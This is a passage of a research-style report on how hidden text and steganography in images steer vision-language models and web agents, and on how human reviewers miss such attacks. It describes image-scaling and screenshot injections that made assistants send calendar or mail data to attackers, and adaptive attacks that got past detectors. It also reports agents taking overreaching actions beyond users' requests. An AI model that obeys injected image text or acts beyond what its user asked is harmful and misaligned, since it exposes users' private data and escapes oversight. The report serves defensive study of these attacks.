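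With a better filter, moderators would still have to tell deliberate messages from chance patterns. People readily see faces and symbols in clouds, windows and tree branches, a tendency called pareidolia, and blurring a picture until a shape appears doesn't reveal whether anyone put it there. Cauberghs asks how either people or AI could tell the difference.

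## Steganography and hidden instructions in laboratory and product tests

A moderation filter can miss a hidden slogan that a person can see. A model, or the software around it, can also pick up something that a person looking at the same image doesn't notice. This may be stored data, which usually does nothing until a program decodes it, or an instruction that the model reads and follows.

### Data stored in pixel values

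Steganography is hiding a message so that nobody notices it exists. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) compares cryptography to a locker and steganography to an inconspicuous hiding spot.

The textbook method for hiding data in an image uses the least significant bit. A computer stores a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, written in eight binary digits. The value 200 is 11001000 and 201 is 11001001. To hide a 1 in a pixel of value 200, the sender changes it to 201, and to hide a 0, the sender leaves it at 200. No pixel changes by more than one brightness level. The recipient recovers the message by reading the last digit of every pixel in order. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels can hold 1,048,576 hidden digits, enough for 131,072 characters or roughly 20,000 English words.

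Such data rarely survives ordinary processing. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 201, 200, 200 and 201, which store the digits 1, 0, 0 and 1. Software that halves the picture's width and height may replace them with one pixel holding their rounded average. That pixel stores only one digit, which has no reliable connection to the message. JPEG compression describes small blocks of the picture as sums of waves and rounds the strength of each wave. A change of one brightness level is usually too small to survive this rounding.

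Even if the file reaches a VLM intact, the model is unlikely to read a message hidden in the last digits of pixel values. Vision encoders learn from captions, and no caption depends on whether a pixel value is 200 or 201. Extracting the message requires a program that collects the right digits. An assistant that can run code could run that program itself, and the message would then enter its input as ordinary words. By contrast, the encoder can read very pale text on a white page as it reads any other text, because the letters are present as shapes.

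*Invisible Injections* (2025) reports that instructions hidden by steganography influenced leading VLMs of the time in 24.3 percent of attempts, so the division may not hold in every case.

### Detecting hidden data

Data that people can't see may still be easy for software to find. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that embedding a message disturbs statistical regularities in a picture, such as the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Steganalysis is the search for those disturbances. A comparison in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) rates data hidden in least significant bits as perfectly recoverable but fully detectable.

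Newer methods use neural networks to spread the message more subtly. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors against twelve hiding methods, seven that hide one picture inside another and five that hide text. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of altered images the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Half the test images were clean, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

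When the training and test images used the same hiding method and came from the same photo collection, the two best detectors had average scores between 0.96 and 1.00. An older detector with hand-designed features averaged about 0.6 on hidden text, which is lower than it would have scored by flagging every image.

The high scores often dropped sharply when the hiding method was unfamiliar. StegNet, one of the two best detectors, scored 0.98 on a method it had trained on and 0.01 on another. Because half the test images were clean, a score of 0.01 means it found at most about 1 percent of the altered ones. Changing only the photo collection could have a similar effect, and for one method it cut StegNet's score from 0.99 to 0.03. The obstacle to using these detectors on a platform is that the platform doesn't know which method an uploader used. Speed isn't a problem, since most of the detectors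 take about 1.5 milliseconds per image.

An image generator can also hide a message in a new picture as it creates it, instead of altering an existing one. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging* reports that neither of two detection models could distinguish such pictures from other generated ones.

None of the eight detectors in *Stego Battlefield* is a VLM, and a purpose-built network extracted each hidden message. The results therefore don't show whether a VLM would notice or read such a message.

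Sun and colleagues also uploaded ten altered images each to X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them and tried to recover the hidden pictures. X and Instagram added no compression in this test, and the hidden pictures survived. Facebook's compression destroyed them every time. This is limited evidence, because the test used only ten images and one hiding method, and a platform can change its processing at any time. A sender can also train a hiding method to withstand a platform's usual compression, so Sun and colleagues suggest that platforms vary their compression at random.

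### How visible an instruction has to be

Visual prompt injection means placing text or patterns in an image so that a model treats them as instructions its user never gave. Compression is a poor defence against injected text, because anything that leaves ordinary text readable to the model will tend to leave the injected text readable too. The patterns are usually small pixel changes that a program has optimised to mislead a model, and some such changes can slightly sway people too.

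An attacker who makes text easier for people to overlook also makes it harder for a model to read. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Image-based Prompt Injection* by placing instructions in photographs and counting how often GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, obeyed them instead of describing the photograph. They then tested eight instructions that had worked at least 90 percent of the time when plainly visible, making 800 attempts at each of five small sizes. The model obeyed 303 times at the largest size, 80 times at the middle one and never at the smallest. When the text blended into its background instead, the best arrangement worked 64 percent of the time.

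These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use, because GPT-4-turbo received the photographs without any question from a user, so the injected text was its only instruction.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested instructions that competed with a model's assigned task. The open model LLaVA-Next-72B had to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options in each of 500 photographs, and it was wrong 9 percent of the time when the photographs were unaltered. Zhu then added text to the photographs telling the model to give a particular wrong answer, under three limits on how much any pixel could change. The error rate rose to 41.2 percent under the strictest limit and 77.0 percent under the loosest.

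Both studies use pixel differences to estimate visibility instead of asking people. This estimate is rough because people may overlook a large change in a busy part of a picture and spot a small one on a plain wall.

### Why better models can be more exposed

To follow a hidden instruction, a model has to read it and then act on it. Zhu separated the two steps by showing several models a picture of a tiger with a plainly visible written instruction on it. Every model could report the text when asked, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-Next-72B and GPT-4, followed it. This test used only one picture, but it suggests that small models were safe partly because they were bad at following instructions.

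Models have also become better at reading small text. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found that most current models can read clean digital text about 5 pixels tall, while older models need 6 to 8 pixels. In *Know When to Zoom*, splitting images into four tiles raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on small details from 38.6 to 67.1 percent. But none of the seven models tested there read any printed code whose text was less than half the readable size, though they almost never made up a reading.

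Blurring or shrinking an image, which helps a moderation system find a hidden slur, would also help an assistant find a hidden command that it would otherwise miss. This hardly matters for a filter that only labels images, but an assistant that can send emails needs some protection against following such commands.

A model that can read a hidden instruction may still not follow it, because developers can train models to ignore instructions from the wrong source. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) measured attack success rates of 47 percent against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no added defences. All three models read well, so reading ability alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

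### What happened in real products

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which described an attack on a product people were already using, Google's command-line tool Gemini CLI. The user saw a harmless picture, but the model received a smaller copy in which a hidden instruction had become legible, and the user's calendar data went to an outside email address. The attack relied on shrinking the image, which would have ruined a message hidden in its least significant bits.

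The firm also demonstrated the mismatch on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio was an especially bad case because it displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image.

According to AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arose only if a user had manually turned off safeguards. Trail of Bits describes the setting, which approved every action without user confirmation, as the default configuration of an outside service that it had connected to Gemini CLI. These descriptions can both be true if Gemini CLI is safe as delivered but becomes unsafe when a user follows the standard steps for connecting something to it. Google's argument covers the theft of the calendar data, but it doesn't address why users should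 see one image while the model gets another.

The other finding came in October from Brave, which makes a web browser. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib examined Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. When a user took a screenshot of a web page to ask about it, Comet's assistant followed instructions in text that was nearly invisible to the user. Comet's code isn't public, so Brave couldn't tell whether the model read the text itself or received it from separate text-recognition software.

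Chaikin and Sahib report that another AI browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open. Such attacks work because the software passes the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. Hiding the text only keeps people from noticing the attack.

Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published the details on October 21. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity had said it fixed an earlier flaw, which Brave disclosed in August, and that on October 22 Perplexity published a post calling malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem. Brave competes with Perplexity for browser users, so it had a reason to look for and publicise such flaws. But Trail of Bits, which Perplexity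 hired to attack Comet before its launch, had found similar weaknesses. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

### Showing people the image the model received

To prevent attacks that exploit image shrinking, Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product has to transform an image, the firm says it should show the user the transformed image, even in tools that normally display only text. The firm advises against simply switching to a shrinking method that seems harder to exploit, because other methods may have their own weaknesses.

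A preview removes the mismatch that Trail of Bits found, provided that the user looks at it. It would have done little against the screenshot attack on Comet, where the person and the model had the same picture but the person couldn't make out the text. A transcript of all the text the model found might work better there, although it would be long for an ordinary web page.

Previews also suit a person who uploads one photograph better than a person who hands a task to an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, because an agent may process a new screenshot before every click. None of the 2026 tests of defences described below measured whether previews help.

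### Telling the model to distrust text in images

The cheapest defence is a standing instruction that anything written in an image is information, not a command. *Repeat-After-Me* tested this and several alternatives on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- an instruction to treat the image as data
- an instruction to use only the tools that the user's own request called for
- heavy JPEG compression
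- halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again, which blurs small text
- a separate model that transcribed the text in the image, in one version leaving out anything that looked like an injection

No single defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. A defence may still work well on one of them, which might be enough for a company that uses only that model. But the researchers did not adapt their attack to any of the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

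Filtering the transcript left the injected instruction in the original image, which the model received alongside the filtered text. A system could pass on the filtered text alone, but the model would then get no other information from the picture.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* that filters can't remove the weakness. He calls prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology", because the systems can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Even a warning in the prompt enters the model as more text, in the same sequence as the image, and the model has to distinguish the instruction to follow from the one to ignore. The attack success rates of 47 and 85 percent show that models differ a good deal in how often they do this correctly, but even 47 percent is far too high for an assistant with access to someone's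 email.

### Detectors and guards for web agents

The most detailed measurements of defences come from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They built 360 test pages that imitate ten real websites. The agent saw an ordinary-looking notice and clicked its button, which led to a page or file the attacker controlled. A person would see the same notice and might well click the button too. Neither a person nor a screenshot-based detector can see where the button leads, because that address exists only in the page's code.

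An attack counted as successful only if the agent requested the file, typed something into a false login page or granted a permission. It failed if a defence raised an alarm before then. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One kind worked from screenshots alone, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

Each defence was tested against two versions of the attack. In the fixed version, the pages were written without knowledge of the defence. In the adapted version, another model had information about how the defence worked and could revise a page over up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

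| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adapted | Agent with page elements, fixed | Agent with page elements, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – | 89.3 | – |
| Three written warnings | 96.5 to 98.7 | 98.7 to 99.3 | 89.4 to 93.7 | 94.8 to 97.4 |
| Worked examples of caution | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| WARD-2B, a trained page detector | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
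| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

Averaged over all the defences tested, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time against both kinds of agent. Most of these defences had already failed against the fixed pages, where attack success averaged 78 and 81 percent, so the result does not show that adaptation defeats otherwise good defences. Several of them had cut success to nearly zero on an older test whose pop-ups stated the malicious request openly. They apparently relied on detecting suspicious wording, which a notice about an expired session does not contain.

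The written warnings did not lower the success rate. Worked examples lowered it for the screenshot agent, perhaps because they showed what to do with a pop-up instead of only stating a principle, but they did not lower it for the other agent.

SnapGuard's good results on the fixed pages look like luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex a screenshot is, and the plain test pages happened to trigger that check. Most of the protection disappeared when the pages changed.

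DeAction was the most effective defence for the agent with page elements. It checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. But on harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, it wrongly interrupted the agent with page elements in 43 of 60 runs and the screenshot agent in 5 of 60. The detectors in the study raised no alarms on those pages. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeAction's original model with the small one that powered the agents, so a stronger model might judge actions better.

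They also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to zero for both agents, but the detector now objected to many legitimate notices:

| Harmless pages flagged | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own pop-ups with legitimate notices, screenshot agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| The same, agent with page elements | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Harmless pop-ups from the older test, screenshot agent | 0% | 45.6% |
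| The same, agent with page elements | 0% | 42.1% |

A detector that flags three-quarters of legitimate notices has mostly learned to recognise pop-ups. The drop to zero is also less impressive because the earlier rates, 91.5 and 87.0 percent, were for the fixed pages. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might get past it, as happened with the other detectors.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. Pages that succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked unchanged on two other open models, from Google and Meta, in 84 to 95 percent of runs on average. All three models are small, and Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on the frontier models that power the best-known commercial agents.

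### Limits on what an agent may do

A product can restrict what any instruction can do, rather than try to recognise bad instructions. Trail of Bits calls this kind of secure design the strongest defence and says that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

Limits on what a model can do have to be enforced in the software. One of the defences in *Repeat-After-Me* told the model which tools it was allowed to use, but a model that obeys an injected command can disregard that instruction as well. If the software blocks each email until the user approves it, the model can't send one on its own. The theft of calendar data through Gemini CLI depended on a setting that had switched such approvals off.

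Every successful attack in the test by Zhang and colleagues ended in a download, typed text on a login page or a granted permission. A browser that asked the user before each of these actions would have interrupted all the attacks, although the user could still have approved the action by mistake. Imperfect, model-based versions of such rules also helped where they applied. The worked examples included a refusal to enter login details, and adapted attacks on the screenshot agent succeeded on 46.7 percent of login pages, compared with 69.8 percent overall. DeAction tended to reject permission requests, and adapted attacks on the agent with page elements succeeded on 43.3 percent of pages with those requests, compared with 74.1 percent overall.

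Some products have adopted limits of this kind. According to Evoke Security (2025), Perplexity's system asks for confirmation before Comet sends an email, changes a calendar or places an order, and notifies the user when it detects something suspicious. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* explains that Gemini does not load images from outside addresses in its answers and removes suspicious links, because an attacker could use such addresses to send out private data. This defence works equally well whether the original instruction came from an email, a web page or a picture.

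Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating an AI agent's browsing from the user's ordinary browsing. An agent that shares the user's session is logged in wherever the user is, so an instruction on one page can make it access the user's bank account or email. They also want agents to open sites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

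Each limit makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't use the user's logins can't check the user's orders, and one that asks before every step saves little time. Asking for confirmation also leaves the decision to the user, who may have no more information than the model about where a button leads. Showing the destination and the data about to be sent in the confirmation request would give the user a basis for deciding.

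### What developers have published

Perplexity has published a test of its detector, BrowseSafe, which checks web pages for injected instructions before the agent acts on them. *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* reports an F1 score of about 0.91, which The Decoder describes as a detection rate of 91 percent. The two measures differ, because a detector with that F1 score could catch every attack while about one in six of its alarms is false, or raise no false alarms but miss about one attack in six.

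The score also doesn't cover pictures. Perplexity built BrowseSafe from a Qwen language model that takes only text, and tested it on imitation web pages with realistic clutter such as comments, banners and hidden elements. Other software would have to extract any text that exists only in a screenshot's pixels before BrowseSafe could examine it. The score is therefore weak evidence about the screenshot flaw that Brave found in Comet.

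Perplexity presents the detector as one of several layers of defense, which is sensible given the results for web agents. If one attack in six gets past the detector and half of those fail at a confirmation step, one in twelve succeeds. But the rates can be multiplied like this only if the layers fail independently, and an innocent-looking notice may get past the detector, the model and the user for the same reason.

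Google (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. Software examines material such as files and emails and blocks it, filters it or lets it through, and an additional reasoning step checks the material that seemed safe. If Gemini withholds an answer, the user sees a banner explaining why. Google says it tests the system with manual and automated attacks and rewards outsiders who report weaknesses. Its description includes no success rates that outsiders could compare with those of other products.

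### How common attacks are

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible on one version of one product with particular settings, but not how often anyone has tried it on real users. Tecnobits' *Orders in a photo* reports no evidence that criminals had exploited the shrinking flaw when the news came out. This is weak evidence that no attacks had occurred, because a victim who saw only a harmless picture would have had little reason to report one.

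Laboratory success rates alone don't show the risk to an average user. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 92 percent on pages they had built to deceive an agent. Estimating the risk to users also requires knowing what share of the images and pages that agents process contain an attack, and only the companies that run the agents have that data.

Even with the traffic data, counting attacks would be difficult because false alarms would outnumber them, as they do with rare hidden images. If one page in 100,000 contained an attack, a detector that flagged 1.1 percent of harmless pages, as WARD-2B did with harmless pop-ups before its retraining, would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that version also missed nearly all the attacks. To count them, a company would have to check by hand both the flagged pages and a sample of the rest.

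## Experiments on human viewers and what they mean for human review

In human review, a person checks a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions before anyone relies on them. This works only when the person can see what they are checking for, and it helps most when people and models fail on different images, because each can then catch what the other misses. Experiments on people suggest that human and model failures overlap somewhat, and that reviewers often accept a wrong answer even when they could have spotted the error.

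### Image changes designed to mislead machines

An adversarial image is a picture that a program has altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers long assumed that such changes did not affect people, who still see a panda in an image that the network classifies as a gibbon.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this assumption on 38 people. They added a stage to ten networks to imitate the blur at the edge of human vision, then altered photographs of cats, dogs, snakes, spiders and two vegetables to fool all ten at once. No pixel changed by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels, which was still enough for people to notice. Participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two labels.

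People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Any damage to a picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers also added the same changes upside down. Most participants did worse when the changes were the right way up (22 of 35 on cats and dogs, for example). In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane, and they chose the one the alteration favoured more often than chance. The alterations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time to look.

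*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit in its later experiments, letting participants compare two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they liked. These experiments are new, with about 390 people in each of the main three. The first experiment is probably the same data as the 2018 study rather than a replication, because its group sizes all match and the two papers share several researchers.

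In one of these experiments, participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others were asked which looked more like a truck. When no pixel changed by more than two brightness levels, people chose the copy altered towards the object they were asked about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the images chose that copy 85.3 percent of the time. A general preference for the sharper copy can't explain the human result, because people's choices depended on the question.

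An effect of two percentage points is far too small to make a reviewer mistake an omelette for a cat. People made few errors when naming what a picture showed, even with changes of up to 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak bias could still matter across a large population, for instance by making a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test such judgements.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much larger effect. They designed their image changes using networks trained to resist adversarial images. They showed the altered images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. About 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared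 with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal.

Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as small, but their measure allows a good deal. They limited the total change to

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²) ≤ 30

where each δ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the number of values in the picture, 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. If the program used the whole allowance evenly, each value would change by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077. That is roughly 20 of 255 brightness levels, ten times the smallest limit in the omelette experiment, and some pixels could change far more. At that size, it is debatable whether the program has fooled people or has simply drawn features of another animal. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

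An earlier dispute suggests caution about how much human and machine vision overlap. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argued that people can anticipate how machines will label adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures and answer options. People seemed to have guessed from superficial features such as colour. This criticism doesn't explain the omelette result, where the pictures stayed the same and only the question changed, but 52 percent is also weak agreement. The overlap seems real but slight for changes of a few brightness levels, and strong only for changes big enough to add visible features.

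### Wrong advice about medical images

A reviewer often sees the model's answer along with the image, and the answer can change the reviewer's decision. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

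| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct advice probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop overstates the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem by measuring people's accuracy on X-rays before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students.

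On these figures, if the AI is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

13.4p − 4.8(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.26 (0.42 for students), which a useful medical system should easily exceed. But in most tests with hidden images, models read fewer than one in ten of the hidden words. If the same effects applied to a model that was right 5 percent of the time, its advice would lower people's accuracy by about 4 points. So a model that helps reviewers on average can still lower their accuracy on the images it misreads.

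Even a reviewer who reads an image correctly may still follow wrong AI advice. In a breast-imaging simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Warnings may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

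Advice from a model can also point a reviewer to something they missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they had revised their readings. When they changed the rating, they cited an overlooked finding and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer who reports more confidence after seeing the model's answer may therefore not have looked at the image again.

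### Captions and screenshots

There is less evidence on how many errors people catch in a model's description of a picture, partly because researchers tend to treat people's judgements as the correct answers. In *PoSh* (2025), the people who marked mistakes in generated descriptions had a correct description to compare them with, which a reviewer at work would not have. *ZINA* (2025) sorted the errors in model-written captions into six types, and only 30 percent of GPT-4o's errors were wrong objects. A reviewer who only checks that everything named is in the picture would miss most of the rest, such as wrong colours, counts and positions.

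Studies of computer-using agents have measured people's errors more directly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that showed its steps and regular screenshots. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 more people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

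In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did half of 16 web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other half. Each page contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. People avoided ten of the tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text reports improvement on 14, apparently counting the ties.) Avoidance of the ticked box rose from 33 percent when working alone to 80 percent when supervising, but each figure is based on only about 11 people.

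Yet the supervisors reported noticing fewer manipulative designs. They often avoided a trick by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, and they gave little attention to parts of the page that the agent ignored. One participant said of the products the agent skipped, "I did not even see other ones." Stopping early is a reasonable safeguard, but it works only if the agent does something that looks odd.

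Attention can fail even when nothing is hard to see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. One prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, which the testers rejected 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making that check the default, and people in a test environment have less to lose than people working on their own files. But the commands were plain text, so poor eyesight or a misleading picture can't explain the failures.

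Asking for approval less often isn't enough to fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group set standing rules for an agent, which cut approval prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. This group blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the user's request than a group that decided on each action separately. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Participants had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which only postponed the decision.

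### When reviewers share a blind spot

How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one missed something. Suppose there are 100 bad images. If each reviewer misses 40 and their misses are independent, the second misses 40 percent of the first one's 40, so 16 images get past both. If the bad content is invisible to everyone, all 100 get through, even with ten reviewers.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Let s be the share of bad images that nobody can see as bad, and m the share of the others that each reviewer misses independently. Two reviewers then miss

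s + (1 − s)m²

With s = 0.2 and m = 0.25, each reviewer still misses 40 of the 100 images, but both miss 25 of them instead of 16. Adding more reviewers can never bring that number below 20. Showing reviewers a different view of the image can, as it did for the annotators who found hidden hateful messages only in blurred copies.

Giving reviewers the same task can also make them miss the same things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, but about 83 percent of the radiologists didn't notice it because they were looking for nodules. Two reviewers with different instructions might therefore catch more than two with the same checklist.

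Reviewers can agree often and still be wrong, because they may overlook the same detail. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students who watched recordings of phone agents agreed 88.4 percent of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, but that figure doesn't measure how often both were wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a check for such errors, in which an expert re-examined 30 runs from a human-labeled collection and counted eight false successes. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but opened one pictured in a mobile screenshot.

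### Checking what goes into a model

A person who checks images before a model reads them also needs a transcript or preview of the model's input. Without one, they will miss content that only the model can read, such as very pale text or an instruction that appears when software shrinks the picture.

People are most valuable here for catching hidden words that models miss. They can read most of these words, at least when they have time to squint or step back and know that there may be something to find. Whether a system benefits depends on how it combines human and model judgments. Suppose 100 images hide a large word and another 100 contain pale text. A person finds 80 of the hidden words and none of the pale text, while a model finds 5 of the hidden words and the pale text in 90 images. If the system flags an image whenever either one finds something, it catches at least 170 of the 200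 images.

Many systems instead show a person only the images that a model has flagged. In the example, the person would see just five of the hidden words, along with the 90 images with pale text, where they would see nothing wrong and dismiss the alarms. The system would catch five images at most, far fewer than the person or the model would catch alone. To prevent this, each alarm should come with evidence that a person can see, such as an enlarged, high-contrast crop of the text. People should also check a sample of the images that the model passed.

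### Checking what comes out

Illusions can mislead a person reviewing a model's answers in two ways. If the model correctly reports that two Müller-Lyer lines are equal, a reviewer who trusts appearances may mark the answer wrong. If the lines differ slightly but the model gives the textbook answer that they are equal, a reviewer who knows the illusion may assume the same and approve the mistake. Disagreement between the reviewer and the model is therefore a poor guide to which answers need checking. Measuring the lines with a ruler, or comparing them in a copy of the figure without the fins, would settle both cases.

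People also make mistakes on ordinary images. Individual raters got about a fifth of the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam wrong, although the questions were meant to be easy. A reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

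The reviewer can answer before seeing the model's answer, which keeps the two judgements separate. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining the cases where a correct decision became incorrect. This takes longer than approving a finished answer, but it shows whether the reviewer is adding anything.

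An agent's proposed action is also hard to review because the evidence against it may not be on the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with invoice data that the user had said not to share. In their study, 80 people made 960 decisions about such requests, using one of four displays. They approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2 percent with a display that quoted the user's original restriction and linked the action's consequence to the earlier steps.

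Most of that improvement came from supplying the information. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 percent, and the remaining difference between the log and the better display could be due to chance. With the better display, the typical decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The display depends on software that records what the agent did. If an injected instruction was invisible in a screenshot, reviewers can see its consequences in the display only if that record is complete.

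### Labelling training data

When people label images to train or test a model, their answers become the standard of correctness, so their errors go uncaught. Illusions are a problem because a figure's appearance and its measurements can support different answers, both defensible. Suppose ten people looking at a Müller-Lyer figure are asked, "Which line is longer?" Six answer "neither" and four name the line with the tails. A majority vote records "neither" and counts the other four answers as errors, although they correctly describe how the figure looks. If the vote goes the other way on the next figure, the training set will use measurement as the standard for one picture and appearance for the other, with no indication of which is wanted.

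Asking a clearer question only partly solves the problem. When Shinozaki and colleagues asked people about the actual features of the figures, the most common answer was still wrong for over a third of the genuine illusions. Labels for physical properties should therefore come from measurements or from the program that drew the figure. Labels for appearance have to come from people, and a data set can store both kinds.

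Some disagreements shouldn't be settled. For the duck-rabbit, the proportion of people who see each animal is more informative than the majority answer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images on the boundary between two categories, where a network is undecided, to make people disagree. It also used a limited amount of each person's data to model how that person differed from others. If such differences are stable, the answer key for borderline images depends partly on who labelled them.

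Adversarial images raise the same problem for developers who train networks to resist them. Developers usually alter a picture and keep its original label, assuming the change hasn't affected what the picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained on total changes of at most 10, but showed people changes of up to 30 on the same scale. At 30, keeping the original label would train a network to disagree with about nine in ten viewers.
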